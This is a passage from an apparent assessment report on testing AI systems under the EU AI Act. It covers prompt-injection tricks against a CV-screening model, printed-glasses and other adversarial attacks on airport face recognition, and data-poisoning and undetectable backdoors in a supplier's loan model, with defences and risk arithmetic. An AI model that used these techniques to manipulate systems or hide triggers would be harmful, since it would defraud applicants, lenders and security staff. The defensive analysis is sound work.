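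The provider then adopts the image method, so the model receives roughly what a recruiter would see. This removes white text on a white page and hidden lists of skills. The protection is not complete, because attackers have also used text too faint for people to notice and images in which an instruction appears only when software shrinks them. The testers can also write openly on the page, and in the third test this works nearly as well as hiding the text.

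Open manipulation is a disadvantage for the attacker because a person can read it. In Barach's benchmark, all four attacks that escaped detection were in plain view. The provider therefore requires the hospital to have a recruiter read every CV on the list before sending invitations. The recruiter judges whether the candidate's experience deserves an interview, without seeing the score, which might influence the decision. This catches a weak CV with a paragraph of praise even if the recruiter does not recognise the praise as an attack. When the recruiter removes a CV, the next candidate moves up, so the honest applicant whom the attack displaced regains a place.

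Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded human reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The testers should therefore mix the manipulated CVs into a normal day's work, as with the payslips in the housing example, and the provider should state in the instructions how many CVs one person can reasonably read in a day. The recruiters also never see the CVs below the cut-off, so the hospital can have them read a random sample of these to find out whether the tool is wrongly rejecting good candidates.

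The last measure is logging. David C recommends recording enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model receives and returns. Failed actions in a log can reveal an attacker who is still practising, but this helps less here because a CV-writing service can practise on its own copy. The logs are more useful afterwards, because if someone publishes a new way of hiding text, the provider can search the stored files for it. At the speed and price that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report for their cheaper detector, checking all 4,000 CVs would take an hour and a half and cost about 40 US cents.

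### The residual risk and the decision

With all the measures in place, 9 of 300 manipulated CVs (3 per cent) reach an interview. If 1 per cent of the hospital's applicants try to manipulate the tool, as in the hireEZ data, there will be 40 attempts and about one undeserved interview a year. With only nine successes, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6 to 5.6 per cent, but even the higher figure gives about two undeserved interviews a year. Both results are within the limit of four.

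The estimate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a CV-writing service sold the best attack to 400 of the applicants, about 12 would get undeserved interviews, three times the limit. The provider cannot know whether this will happen, but it can calculate how many attempts it would take to reach the limit, which is about 133 at a success rate of 3 per cent and about 70 at 5.6 per cent. In either case, recruiters should have caught more than ten manipulated CVs by then. The provider can therefore require the hospital to report the tenth one each year, and repeat the tests when it receives that report.

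Under these conditions, the provider can reasonably accept the tool. The draft European standard would require a justification for alternative measures, and the four test results can support it.

Suppose another employer of the same size wants the tool to send invitations and rejections without anyone reading the CVs. The model and the attacks are the same, but 25 per cent of attempts now succeed. Forty attempts would produce ten undeserved interviews, and as few as 17 would put the provider over its limit. The provider could truthfully argue that no better defence exists, but Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act still require an acceptable residual risk and a resilient system. David C thinks language models may be unsuitable for this kind of use, and the provider should refuse to sell the tool for it.

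An approval also applies only to the version the provider tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the successor to Fable 5.1 appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. A provider that switches to a new model has to repeat the fixed and adaptive tests, because an attack that failed on the old model may work on the new one.

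## Manipulated inputs: assessing a face recognition system

Suppose an airport wants to put face recognition cameras at a staff entrance. The system would compare everyone who walks up with photographs of 2,000 workers and open the gate for those it recognises. It would also alert the guards if it recognised any of 30 banned former workers. Because it identifies people from a list without their having to do anything, it presumably counts as remote biometric identification, a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. Unless the provider can fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications, it will need a notified body to assess the system. The harmonised standard on cybersecurity is still a draft.

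Attackers may attempt impersonation, getting the model to mistake them for a particular other person, which would open the gate. They may instead attempt dodging, where they only need the model not to recognise them, and this is enough for a banned worker.

### A pair of printed glasses

The first adversarial examples were edited image files. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues simulated attackers who could alter every pixel of their own faces. Every attempt at dogding and impersonation succeeded, with an average change per pixel of 1.7 on a colour scale of 0 to 255. People would probably not notice such small changes, but an attacker could not physically wear them. Just printing and scanning a pattern altered its pixels by 22.9 on average.

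The researchers therefore put the pattern on glasses. They photographed the wearer, drew frames onto the photographs, calculated how each colour in the frames affected the model's answer, and adjusted the colours up to 300 times. At each step they shifted and tilted the frames slightly, so the pattern would still work if the glasses slipped. They also favoured smooth patterns in colours their printer could reproduce. The calculation could take over four hours on a laptop, and a printed frame cost about 22 US cents. The method requires the model's parameters.

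Three of the researchers then wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They attacked two models, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, and took 30 to 50 photographs in each session. Dodging worked in 80 to 100 per cent of the photographs, although one wearer needed larger frames against one model.

To test impersonation, the researchers randomly chose a target for each wearer on each model, giving six pairings. In four of them, 88 to 100 per cent of the photographs fooled the model, and in the other two about 16 per cent did. When the model needed 85 or 90 per cent confidence to accept anyone, the six success rates became 100, 100, 75, 48, 0 and 0 per cent. The stricter threshold also caused about 8 per cent of genuine users to be rejected.

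Photographs from one session share a wearer, a target and a pair of glasses, so the experiment is closer to six impersonation attempts than to a few hundred. The variation between targets matters at the airport because an attacker can impersonate any of the 2,000 workers, so one easy target is enough.

Later experiments had mixed results. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), glasses made with a newer method fooled the models on a computer but failed in front of a camera. Stickers did better, though they succeeded at impersonation only about half as often in physical tests as in digital ones. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a patch that ten people tried indoors. It also fooled a model that the researchers had not used to design it, but it was conspicuous, and they did not try it on a commercial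 product. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), flat accessories work less well against commercial systems, and software that looks for fakes can detect them. An assessor therefore can't use the 2016 figures to predict how a current product will perform, and needs to have people test it wearing glasses and patches made for that product.

### Tests with photographs and masks

Laboratories already test face recognition with printed photographs, videos on a tablet and masks. Standards writers call these presentation attacks, because the attacker presents something misleading to the camera. In ISO/IEC 30107-3, ISO (2023) sets out how to test the software that detects them and how to report the results. A glossary by a security company, VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, names three main measurements:

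- **APCER** is the share of fakes of one type that the detector takes for a real face.
- **BPCER** is the share of real users that the detector takes for fakes.
- **IAPMR** is the share of impostors' fakes that the system matches to the person they imitate.

VU Security points out that the standard has no pass levels. The "Level 1" and "Level 2" in advertisements come from iBeta, a test laboratory that applies the standard's method. Level 1 uses cheap, easily made fakes, and the higher levels use more elaborate ones.

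Laboratories score each type of fake separately, according to *ISO 30107*, an unofficial summary. Suppose the airport's detector stops all 500 printed photographs but lets through 8 of 20 silicone masks. The pooled error rate would be only 1.5 per cent, even though anyone with a mask would have a 40 per cent chance of getting through.

As with manipulated CVs, finding no successful attacks is weaker evidence of security when fewer attempts were made. If 150 prints all fail, the true success rate is probably below 2 per cent. Good masks cost far more than prints, so a laboratory may try only 20, and even if all 20 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

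A clean result for photographs and masks is also little evidence that a system can resist printed glasses, because the wearer's face is real and alive. A laboratory can test the glasses as another type of fake, but only if it chooses to include them. The standard covers people who hide their identity as well as impostors. Its list of abbreviations in the Czech database nlfnorm.cz includes separate rates for "concealers", which an assessor would need for the airport's banned workers.

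Some attacks get past the detector or fall outside the test. *Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a theatre illusion made with reflections, using consumer electronics to place a reflected pattern between the camera and the face. The researchers report that the attack can evade face recognition and presentation attack detection at the same time, and that it can also evade software that looks for photographs blended from two faces. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) describes an attack that the researchers place outside ISO's definition of a presentation attack.

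An attacker may also bypass the camera and feed the system a false image. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* proposes a separate specification for detecting such attacks and leaves presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover the security of the system as a whole, so a notified body cannot use a good test report under that standard as proof that the gate is secure.

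### Accuracy under the strongest known attacks

Researchers use public benchmarks to compare how well models withstand small digital changes to images. RobustBench ranks models by the share of test images they classify correctly under AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a more effective attack on it. One ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories such as cats and lorries, and allows the attacker to change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

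In April 2026, the best model in this ranking was right on 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures and 73.71 per cent of attacked ones. Attackers could therefore spoil about one in five of its correct answers. An ordinary model was right on 94.78 per cent of pictures without an attack and none under attack.

Testing with AutoAttack alone is not enough. The runner-up scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a modified attack lowered its score to 73.10 per cent. Another model's score fell from 18.5 to 7.4 per cent. Defences for language models also fail under adaptive attacks, usually by a wider margin.

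On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the best result in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 78.80 per cent without an attack and 62.12 per cent when the attacker may change each value by only 4 steps. Bunzel also calculated how much ordinary accuracy developers give up for robustness, which most papers leave out. Across 30 robust ImageNet models, the average loss was 8.5 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary model by 13 points.

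None of these pictures comes from a face recognition test, so the percentages do not apply to the airport, but the trade-off probably does. If a more robust model wrongly refused 3 workers in 100 instead of the old model's 1, the airport would have 60 people waiting at the gate every morning instead of 20.

A notified body should ask which attacks the provider ran. *FACESEC*, a test framework for face recognition, varies four things: whether the attacker alters pixels or wears something, how much the attacker knows about the model, whether the aim is dodging or impersonation, and whether one pattern has to work for many people. A provider that reports a single robustness figure has usually tested only one combination of these.

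Three of AutoAttack's four methods use the model's parameters, which a notified body may see only if other means are insufficient, so it can start with attacks that just query the model. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that returned only the three most likely names and their scores. All four of their digital impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries.

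### A proof that small changes make no difference

A model that has resisted every attack tried so far may still fail against the next one. Certified robustness avoids this problem with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given image, whatever method the attacker uses.

The most widely used technique for large models is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large a change to the input its guarantee covers. The system makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to every pixel, runs the model on each copy to identify the person, and takes the most frequent answer. The strength of the noise is σ (sigma), its standard deviation on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. At σ = 0.5, the photograph looks heavily grained, but a person can still make out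 its subject.

Let *p* be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the same answer. The certified radius, the distance within which no change can alter the majority, is then

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

A share *p* of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its mean. For *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

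The proof rests on the fact that changing the photograph by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*. Most of the moved cloud overlaps with the old one, where the model's answers are known. Cohen and colleagues worked out the least favourable model that fits those answers. Its boundary between one person and another is a flat surface lying straight across the direction of the change. Even for that model, the share of copies that keep the old answer is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a number. In the example, this works out as follows:

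| Size of the change | Smallest possible share of copies with the old answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

Beyond 1.16, the original answer may lose its majority, but it may also remain the majority answer because a real model is seldom as unfavourable as the one in the proof.

The true share is unknown, so the assessor estimates it from a sample. If the system identifies worker A in 99,100 of 100,000 copies, the true share is at least 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence. If it does so in 991 of 1,000, the lower bound at the same confidence is only about 0.978, and the radius shrinks to 1.0. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the assessor could not certify a radius of more than about 1.9 at this noise level.

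### What a distance of 1.16 covers

To measure the distance between two images, the assessor takes the difference in each colour value, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. A distance of 1.16 is enough to change 1,000 of them by 9 steps out of 255, or all of them by three-quarters of a step. In the ImageNet ranking, AutoAttack may change every value by 4 steps, which is a distance of about 6. That is about five times the distance the certificate covers, and most people would still not notice the changes.

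The frames that Sharif and colleagues printed cover about 6.5 per cent of the image, or 9,800 colour values. If they change each value by 100 steps on average, the distance is about 39. A radius of 1.16 would cover glasses only if they changed each value by no more than 3 steps, which would make them practically invisible. A radius of 39 with *p* = 0.99 would require noise more than 30 times stronger, which would make any face unrecognisable. Patches, masks and most changes in lighting also fall outside the radius for the same reason.

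A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker wearing printed glasses stands in front of the camera, the system may identify nearly all the noisy copies of the photograph as worker A. It would then correctly certify that small changes to the photograph would not change this answer, and it would open the gate to the attacker.

Test results therefore count only images that the model classifies correctly and can also certify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a strong smoothed model on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. The model classified 74.4 per cent of the images correctly. It was correct with a certified radius of at least 1.0 on 52.4 per cent, and with a radius of at least 1.5 on 34.8 per cent. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 37 per cent at a radius of 1.0.

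Even a perfect score would be of limited use at the gate. An attacker who can alter the image on its way from the camera to the model has no reason to keep the change small, because nobody is looking at the image. They would send a photograph of worker A instead. The airport can prevent this with ordinary security, by having the camera sign its images and the system reject any without a valid signature.

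Small changes matter more when a person also sees the picture. Suppose new workers upload a photograph for the airport's records, and a clerk checks that it shows the right person. A worker could submit a picture that looks normal to the clerk but which the model matches to an accomplice. If the system's answer for the uploaded picture has a certified radius of 1.16, the assessor knows that no alteration smaller than 1.16 can have changed the answer.

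### What the computation costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies of it on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, a notified body could certify 1,000 test photographs in about 31 hours on one card, and the airport could check 2,000 uploaded photographs in 61 hours. *RRISE* (2026) notes that all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's usual test set would take more than 1,500 hours.

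This is manageable in a laboratory, but 110 seconds is too long for a worker to wait at a gate. The system could instead take its majority from 100 noisy copies in about 0.15 seconds, without calculating a radius. In one test by Cohen and colleagues, a system using 100 copies declined to answer for 12 per cent of the photographs because the vote was too close. The laboratory's certificates would apply only to the photographs it tested, so the airport would have to assume that future photographs will be similar. The product must also use the noisy copies and the vote, because a certificate for the smoothed system does not apply to the model on its own.

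Researchers have reduced the computation required. The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds it up nearly tenfold. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace about 2,000 runs of the model with 51, of which only one is for the certificate, but they give up the guarantee for each image. In their ImageNet test, which used a radius of only 0.14, the method guaranteed that on average it would approve a changed answer for at most 5 per cent of inputs, and the share of photographs it could certify fell from 70 to 56 per cent.

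An average measures how a product performs overall, but it is a weaker guide to the gate's security because the failures that make up the 5 per cent may not be spread evenly. If they clustered among a few workers' faces, an attacker who identified those faces could succeed far more often.

### Formal methods and ISO/IEC 24029

Other proofs need no random noise and instead use formal methods, which show mathematically that a network has a certain property. The first part of ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, is a 2021 technical report that distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods.

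One such method replaces each pixel's value with a range. If a pixel has a brightness of 120 and the attacker may change it by up to 2, the method enters "118 to 122". It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each result could take. If worker A's lowest possible score is above everyone else's highest, no permitted change can alter the answer. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the values that can actually occur.

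ISO/IEC 24029-2 helps an assessor replace "the system is robust" with a statement about one property, a defined set of inputs and a named method, which another laboratory can check. The standard does not specify how large a change a gate should withstand or what share of photographs must pass.

Size is the main obstacle to such proofs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) used a seven-layer network and small images, and allowed changes of only 1 step out of 255 for the largest of them. The face recognition model that Sharif and colleagues attacked ten years earlier had 39 layers. Proofs for small networks can be very exact. RobustBench lists an older five-layer model with a proof covering 32.24 per cent of its pictures, and the strongest attack left 32.64 per cent correct. But the model was right on only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures.

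*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extends a different kind of exact proof to models with one to two billion parameters. The network is built so that its output can never change by more than its input does. The radius can then be calculated directly from the top answer's lead over the others, without thousands of noisy copies. But a provider has to design its model this way from the start, so a notified body cannot apply the method to a finished product of another design.

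### What a notified body could certify today

Article 14 of the AI Act already bars the airport from acting on a remote identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions only in areas such as policing and border control. Two guards could compare each arrival with the stored photograph, but then the automatic gate would save hardly any work.

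A badge is more practical. The worker holds it to a reader, and the system compares the face with that one person's photograph. An attacker then needs a stolen badge and cannot choose the easiest of 2,000 faces. In the 2016 experiment, two of the six pairings never succeeded once a match required the model's confidence to pass a threshold. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A provider that sold only this version might therefore not need a notified body, but the airport should still ask for the same tests.

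Suppose testers know the model and design glasses and patches for 40 pairings of an attacker and a worker. The gate opens for 14 of the pairings. The provider then requires a guard at the entrance who makes everyone remove glasses and anything else covering the face. The testers switch to make-up, and 2 of 40 new pairings succeed. With so few pairings, the true rate could be as high as 17 per cent. If ten stolen badges a year reached someone prepared to try this, the airport could expect one intruder every two years at the observed rate, and fewer than two a year at 17 per cent. All ten would get through an unguarded gate that checked only badges.

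On this evidence, an assessor could approve the gate. The certificate should list how many fakes of each type were tried and how many got through, with separate results for glasses, patches and make-up. It should make the badge, the guard and the signed camera images conditions of use. If the provider has smoothed the model that checks uploaded photographs, the certificate can also give the radius and the share of test photographs that reached it.

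The search for banned workers is harder to approve. A banned worker will not show a badge. The two guards who confirm each alarm protect people the system wrongly flags, but they never see the people it misses. If printed glasses work as well against this product as they did in 2016, at least 80 per cent of the photographs of a banned worker wearing them will raise no alarm. At most, an assessor could accept the search as an aid for spotting people who make no effort to hide, provided the airport does not reduce its other checks. If the provider wants to sell it as a replacement for those checks, the notified body should refuse the certificate.

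## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors: assessing a model from a supplier

A software firm sells lenders a tool that reads loan applications and recommends whether to approve them. Credit checks are a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, and the firm, as the provider, does its own assessment of the tool. The firm downloaded the tool's language model from a supplier and trained it further on 40,000 past loan files.

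The model might approve every application containing a certain misspelt street name. The supplier may have planted this backdoor. An outsider may have poisoned the supplier's training data, for example by publishing web pages that the supplier later collected. Or someone may have swapped the model file on its way to the firm. The model behaves the same way in all three cases, but different checks could have protected the firm in each.

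### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A test on 10,000 past applications will show whether the model underrates self-employed applicants, because many of those applications come from self-employed people. The same test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor triggered by the misspelt street name, because hardly anyone writes that misspelling by chance. Even if it appeared in one ordinary application in a million, the test would have only a 1 per cent chance of including it, and a single wrong answer would look like any other mistake.

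*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. A dishonest supplier could keep a secret method of getting any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, and sell that method to the bank's customers. A backdoor can also harm people who know nothing about it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) gives the example of a tax agency whose supplier hides a blacklist in the model, and the people on it are likely to face an audit. If the loan classifier contained a blacklist, the bank would refuse applicants who could repay.

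The trigger can be the current year in the model's instructions rather than a word, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), so a test in 2026 would not expose a backdoor triggered by the year 2027. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers made of several pieces of text scattered through a conversation, and one that consists of training the model further. The firm trains the model further on its loan files, so it has to test the model again afterwards.

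Models also develop such weaknesses without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year research programme of the US intelligence community. The programme found that models learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker may be able to exploit like a planted trigger. An assessor who finds a trigger therefore cannot assume that the supplier is dishonest.

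### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that an attacker controls, which made large models seem hard to poison. To control 0.1 per cent of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters, an attacker might need about 155,000 documents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

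Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random words. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

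The researchers found the same pattern when they trained existing models further, as the loan firm does. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results do not show that 250 web pages would compromise a leading commercial model. Such models can be far larger than 13 billion parameters, and suppliers train them further to be helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the original training text survives that further training. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic adds that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safeguards than ones that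 produce gibberish, and that attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into the training data. A backdoor that approves loans might need more than 250 documents, but the firm cannot rely on the size of the supplier's training data to dilute the poison.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on only these lists never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

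Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing links German to the name in particular. Once the training data also includes the task without the name and without the influence of German, the model can learn that link. The effect requires clean data of a similar kind, and unrelated data did not produce it. It also appeared in a small image classifier trained on digits, some of them mislabelled and marked with a white patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the classifier gave the intended wrong label to 60.5 per cent of marked test digits, up from 9.8 per cent.

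This matters if the loan firm buys 5,000 extra loan files from a data broker. It might train a copy of the model on those files alone, find nothing wrong and add them to its own 40,000. That test would miss a backdoor that appears only when the model is trained on both sets together, so the firm should test the model trained on all 45,000 files.

### Why inspecting the data fails at scale

Suppose the supplier opens its training data to the firm. The data contains a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. If the firm's staff read a million documents at random, each poisoned document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The probability that the sample misses all 250 is 0.999<sup>250</sup>, or about 78 per cent, so the staff have a 22 per cent chance of reading at least one. At a minute per document, the reading would take one person about ten years. For a 95 per cent chance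 of reading at least one, the staff would need to read nearly 12 million documents, which would take one person about 120 years.

Staff also have to recognise a poisoned document when they see one. If they recognise only half of those they see, the 22 per cent falls to 12 per cent. Random gibberish is easy to spot, but the number lists in the German experiment contained no German words, and nobody could have guessed their purpose by reading them.

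Software can search all one billion documents. A filter that catches every poisoned document and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless ones will produce a million false alarms, or about 4,000 for every real find. The supplier can discard everything the filter flags, because losing 0.1 per cent of the data does little harm. However, a filter built to find gibberish will not find number lists.

The firm will seldom get to examine the training data, since many suppliers do not publish it. A notified body may have a legal right to see the training data of a system it assesses, but the same calculation applies to its search.

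### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

The firm can test the finished model instead, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this can fail as well. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if the time it needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Trying every possibility might reveal the backdoor, but would take impossibly long. The scope of the proof depends on the tester's access to the model.

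The proof covers any classifier if the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. The supplier adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes the decision when it finds one. Anyone can verify such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. In a loan application, the signature could sit in details that nobody examines closely. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so even querying both the model and the clean original will not reveal an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse.

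A tester who can read the weights might notice the extra component, because this construction does not hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a separate result for such testers, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish them from honest ones, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. One version of this proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

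The language model in the loan tool has many layers, and its weights come from training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 result for testers with full access does not apply to such models, because nobody knows what distribution their weights should follow. Two other papers extend the 2022 result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if honest suppliers also scramble their models with a technique that remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a class of deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. Its backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical.

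Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the lattice-based construction from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those found with the key. The trainer therefore gains little from the tampering, even though it stays hidden.

Access to the weights therefore matters for the loan firm. If it rents the model and can only send queries, it can never rule out a backdoor by testing. Nobody has proved that a search must fail when the firm has the weights of an ordinary language model, but no known search is certain to succeed.

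An outsider who can only poison data has less power than a dishonest supplier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that reach the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model the rule that recognises a trigger, a defender can learn the rule the same way. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, defenders could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

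Kaneko's result helps the firm respond to an incident but not discover a backdoor, because the defender must already have examples of the trigger. If investigators have gathered a few hundred fraudulent applications, they may be able to reconstruct the rule instead of blocking one misspelling at a time.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues explain how a user might remove a backdoor without detecting it, which they compare to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Their method builds on an old way of correcting faulty programs.

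A program might add numbers and keep only the last two digits of the result, but give wrong answers to 15 per cent of questions. To find 37 + 45 without asking for it directly, a user can pick a random number, say 28, and ask for 37 + 28 and 45 − 28. The answers should be 65 and 17, and the user then asks for 65 + 17, which is 82. If the errors are scattered at random, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most frequent result. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 37 + 45 gains nothing, because the user almost never asks that question.

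Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some machine learning models and require the user only to send queries. But the correct answers must have a simple structure, such as being close to a weighted sum of the inputs. A credit score calculated from income, debts and years in a job might qualify. No such formula is known for free text in which applicants describe their work and plans, so these methods do not yet help with the loan tool.

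Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the model's answers to noisy copies of an input, also doesn't require detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that it is not an effective defence here. It assumes that the model answers correctly for most inputs close to the real one, and a dishonest supplier can corrupt the answers to all of them at once.

### The checks that remain

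| Check | Access the assessor needs | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where data and weights came from | The supplier's documents | The supplier has stated its sources, and someone can trace them later |
| Signed files | The model file and the supplier's public key | Nobody has changed the file since the supplier signed it |
| Tests with known triggers | Queries | These triggers have no effect |
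| Scans that search for unknown triggers | The weights | The scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it can recognise |
| Comparison with a second model | Queries to both models | The two models agree on the inputs compared |
| Limits on what the system may do | The software around the model | A backdoor can do no more damage than the limits allow |

A "software bill of materials" lists a product's components. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what one for AI should contain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, this includes how the supplier produced each model's weights and where the data sets came from. The list is voluntary, but *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that it could help companies meet some obligations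 under the AI Act.

If someone later exposes a poisoned website, the firm can use an entry such as "public web pages, collected in March" to find out whether its model may have learned from that site. The entry does not show that the pages were clean, and a dishonest supplier can write false records. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a supplier prove that it ran the agreed training on the agreed data, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the customer would also have to verify the random numbers used in training. The proof takes far more computation than the training, and it does not suit a customer who also relies on the supplier's expertise.

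A supplier can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file, and sign it with a secret key. If someone then changes even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, offers tools for signing models of any size. A valid signature confirms that the file is the one its creators intended, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. This protects the firm from a swapped file, but not from a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier signed it. A firm that only rents access to the model can't make this check because it never receives the file.

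The firm can scan a model for known triggers with queries alone, but it needs the weights to search for unknown ones. Teams in the TrojAI programme mainly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more successful but takes a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for large language models because they have too many possible inputs and triggers.

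Newer scanners do better under test conditions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced one for models with published weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. As with filters against prompt injection, an attacker who knows the method can design a backdoor to evade it.

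A scanner can be useful even if it does not find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that misbehaves when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method produced a group of similar phrases. None of them activated the backdoor, but an assessor would have known from them where to look.

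**A second model.** The loan firm can send each application to another supplier's model and refer disagreements to a loan officer. This can work even against the backdoor based on digital signatures, which a tester without the key has no realistic chance of activating before the sale. To use the backdoor, a fraudster has to submit an application that activates it, and a second model without the backdoor may well reject that application. If the models disagree on 5 per cent of ordinary applications, a lender that receives 20,000 a year will have 1,000 to check. The second model must be independent, because if both suppliers collected the same 250 poisoned pages, both models may approve the same fraudulent application.

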